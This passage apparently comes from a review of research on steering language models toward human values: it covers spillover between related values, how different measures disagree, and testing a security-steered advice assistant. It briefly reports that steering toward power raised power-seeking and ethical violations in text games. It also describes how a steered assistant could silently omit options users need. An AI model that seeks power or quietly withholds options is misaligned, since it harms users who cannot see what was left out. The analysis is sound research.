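A value system should guide what a model does as well as how it describes itself. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asks whether models act in line with the values they state. Chen and Shen built on that paper's method to create their scenes and actions. The models only rate the actions, though, so the results fall somewhere between stated values and behavior. Chen and Shen also limit their claims to "value states", meaning judgments in particular situations, rather than lasting dispositions.

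The results of steering experiments depend on the form of the test. The table gives the average rise in the target value, across ten values and five languages, when Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B. They used their vectors from ordinary and prompted answers, first whole and then with each vector's component along the other removed.

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free text (0 to 10) |
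|---|---|---|
| From ordinary answers | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| From prompted answers | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Ordinary, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The full vectors moved questionnaire ratings by 35% to 44% of the scale's range, but free-text scores by only about 10%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o scored the free text, so the last two rows are better evidence. The part found only in prompted answers raised questionnaire scores more than three times as much as the part found only in ordinary answers, yet the two had almost the same effect on free text. A value prompt seems to shift a model's questionnaire answers toward that value more than it shifts the model's writing.

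Some evidence of opposition comes from behavior. The same researchers tested steered models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that scores players' choices for power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering toward power raised both scores, and steering toward benevolence lowered both. These results are better evidence than questionnaire answers that power and benevolence conflict in a model's behavior. However, they cover only one pair of opposing values, so they don't show that the full set of values forms a circle.

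### Whether spillover is wanted

Abootorabi and colleagues treat human-like spillover as the mark of a sound steering method. Their best argument is that valuing security partly means giving up some novelty and independence for it, so a vector that raises security and changes nothing related has probably failed to capture the value and may stop working when the questions change. Spillover that follows a known pattern also lets developers anticipate side effects. The researchers suggest that steering a surface behavior such as politeness could be less predictable, because it might reduce honesty or increase conformity.

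Human-like spillover isn't necessarily desirable. Achievement conflicts with benevolence in people partly because ambitious people have less time for others. An assistant that helps one user win a promotion has no less time for the next user, so it doesn't need to reproduce that conflict. Developers can also check whether a steering vector relies on shortcuts by testing it on new kinds of questions, without requiring scores on any other value to fall.

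Chen and Shen take nearly the opposite view. They count any unintended co-movement as a tax, even when the change looks beneficial, because it means the developer has less control. Developers may not have checked a change they didn't request. Extra benevolence, for example, could look harmless in testing and later turn into flattery or overprotectiveness.

Some values overlap in meaning. An assistant that came to care more about the welfare of strangers but no more about the welfare of friends would be odd, yet the tax treats the natural rise in benevolence as a drawback. Chen and Shen acknowledge that their measure is descriptive, sets no threshold for acceptable behavior and needs human judgment to interpret.

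Their evidence that co-movement is risky is also weak. They report that the most strongly coupled values, which they call coordination hubs, shift more toward extreme ratings after steering. But the vertical axis of their chart is labeled with the coupling score, and hubs would score higher on that by definition.

Pan and colleagues let the user decide whether related values should rise together. The user gives each value a weight, and the method should move each value by exactly that amount. Someone who wants two related values to rise together gives both a positive weight, such as 0.7 and 0.3. This separates unintended overlap between vectors from a connection between values that the user endorses.

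A weight of zero is ambiguous because the method holds that value still, but the user may not have thought about it. A value missing from the list gets no protection. The correction also controls the model's activations, not its answers. When Pan and colleagues tested five mixed requests on 100 questions each, corrected steering beat uncorrected steering by 4.45 points on their target-minus-others score, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). They consider that score too coarse for mixed requests.

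Spillover is useful to Poole and Jahanbakhsh because they could steer toward only two values at a time but wanted advice that fitted a user's priorities among 19. If steering toward each value also moves its neighbors and opposites in the expected directions, two vectors can approximate much of a whole profile. This approach makes sense for a user whose own values follow the circle.

Many people care about values that the circle treats as opposites. In the survey cited earlier, openness to change and conservation correlated at −0.67. If the scores are normally distributed, about 27% of people who are above average on one are also above average on the other. Spillover would push advice for these users away from something they care about. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompts also named up to two relevant values that the user considered unimportant, so they didn't rely on spillover alone. Removing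 that instruction made the answers fit users' profiles less well.

These views differ partly because Abootorabi and colleagues judge steering methods, while the others are more concerned with what the steered model does for its users. A developer can use the circle to choose a method and still reject the side effects in a product. For a product, Pan and colleagues' approach is the best starting point, provided the developer then checks the answers, because it requires someone to decide what should happen to each value.

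### Raising security in an advice assistant

Suppose a company has an assistant that gives advice about money, work and family, and steers it toward security so that it takes fraud and debt more seriously. If the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, tradition lies between security and conformity, so conformity is two steps (72 degrees) from security. A one-point rise in security should then raise conformity by 0.31 and lower self-direction, which is directly opposite security, by one point. With Schwartz's original nine directions, conformity shares a direction with tradition and is one step (40 degrees) from security, so conformity should rise by 0.77 and self-direction should fall by 0.94.

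The operator can't assume that this will happen. In GPT-4o, a security prompt raised conformity, but it raised self-direction even more. The operator should therefore treat the prediction as a reason to test both values.

Conflicts between values are common in requests for advice. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found them in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

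Some spillover is acceptable when it serves the user's purpose. If someone asks whether to send savings to a person they met online, an answer that urges them to follow the bank's fraud procedure is more conformist and probably better. The user loses a little independence but is less likely to lose a lot of money. It also matters that the user can see the reason for the caution and still choose otherwise.

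The same shift can harm someone who asks how to leave a controlling family, report an employer's misconduct or give up the religion they grew up in. An assistant that favors security and conformity may present staying or keeping quiet as the sensible choice and leave out workable alternatives. The user never sees the unsteered answer, so they can't tell that anything is missing. The harm falls mainly on people who value self-direction highly, and it is worse when the operator benefits, as an employer would from an assistant that discourages complaints.

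A more precise target may help. Personal security could favor leaving a dangerous home, while societal security could favor preserving order. In Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues found that some neurons involved in expressing security, whether or not the model is prompted to, respond to institutional risk and safety. A vector for "security" might therefore also make the model defer to institutions, which the operator never wanted. Steering toward personal security, or instructing the assistant to point out financial risks, is closer to the original aim.

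Before release, the operator should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same questions, along with answers under an unrelated instruction. Besides scores for all ten values, it should measure things that affect users directly:

- how often the assistant identifies a real danger, and how often it warns about a trivial one
- whether it treats the user's own plan as a real option and explains how to carry it out
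- how often it tells the user to defer to family, an employer or an institution without giving a reason

The questions should include many in which security and independence conflict, because an average over all topics can hide the damage. When Pan and colleagues estimated the effect of a small push on individual questions, the standard deviation across questions was almost 12 times the average effect. Their corrected steering also worked better on questions that already involved the target value, scoring 21.5 points compared with 8.2 on others. An assistant could therefore show no average loss of self-direction and still give worse advice to someone who wants to leave home.

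The operator should also decide in advance how much change to accept. Suppose it will tolerate a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the share of answers that treat the user's plan as a real option. If steering changes the verdict on one question in five but leaves the overall share the same, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level needs about 500 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop. A test with 20 questions, like some in the steering literature, would detect only very large harms. The operator needs about 500 questions for each kind of request it wants to protect, such as requests about family or work.

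If the assistant fails, the operator can add self-direction as a value to protect, or drop the vector and write a better instruction. In Pan and colleagues' climate experiment, telling the model which value to emphasize scored 16.9 points and corrected steering scored 14.0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An instruction can also state the limit directly by telling the assistant to explain the risks and then help with whatever the user decides. The operator would still have to repeat the tests on the new version.
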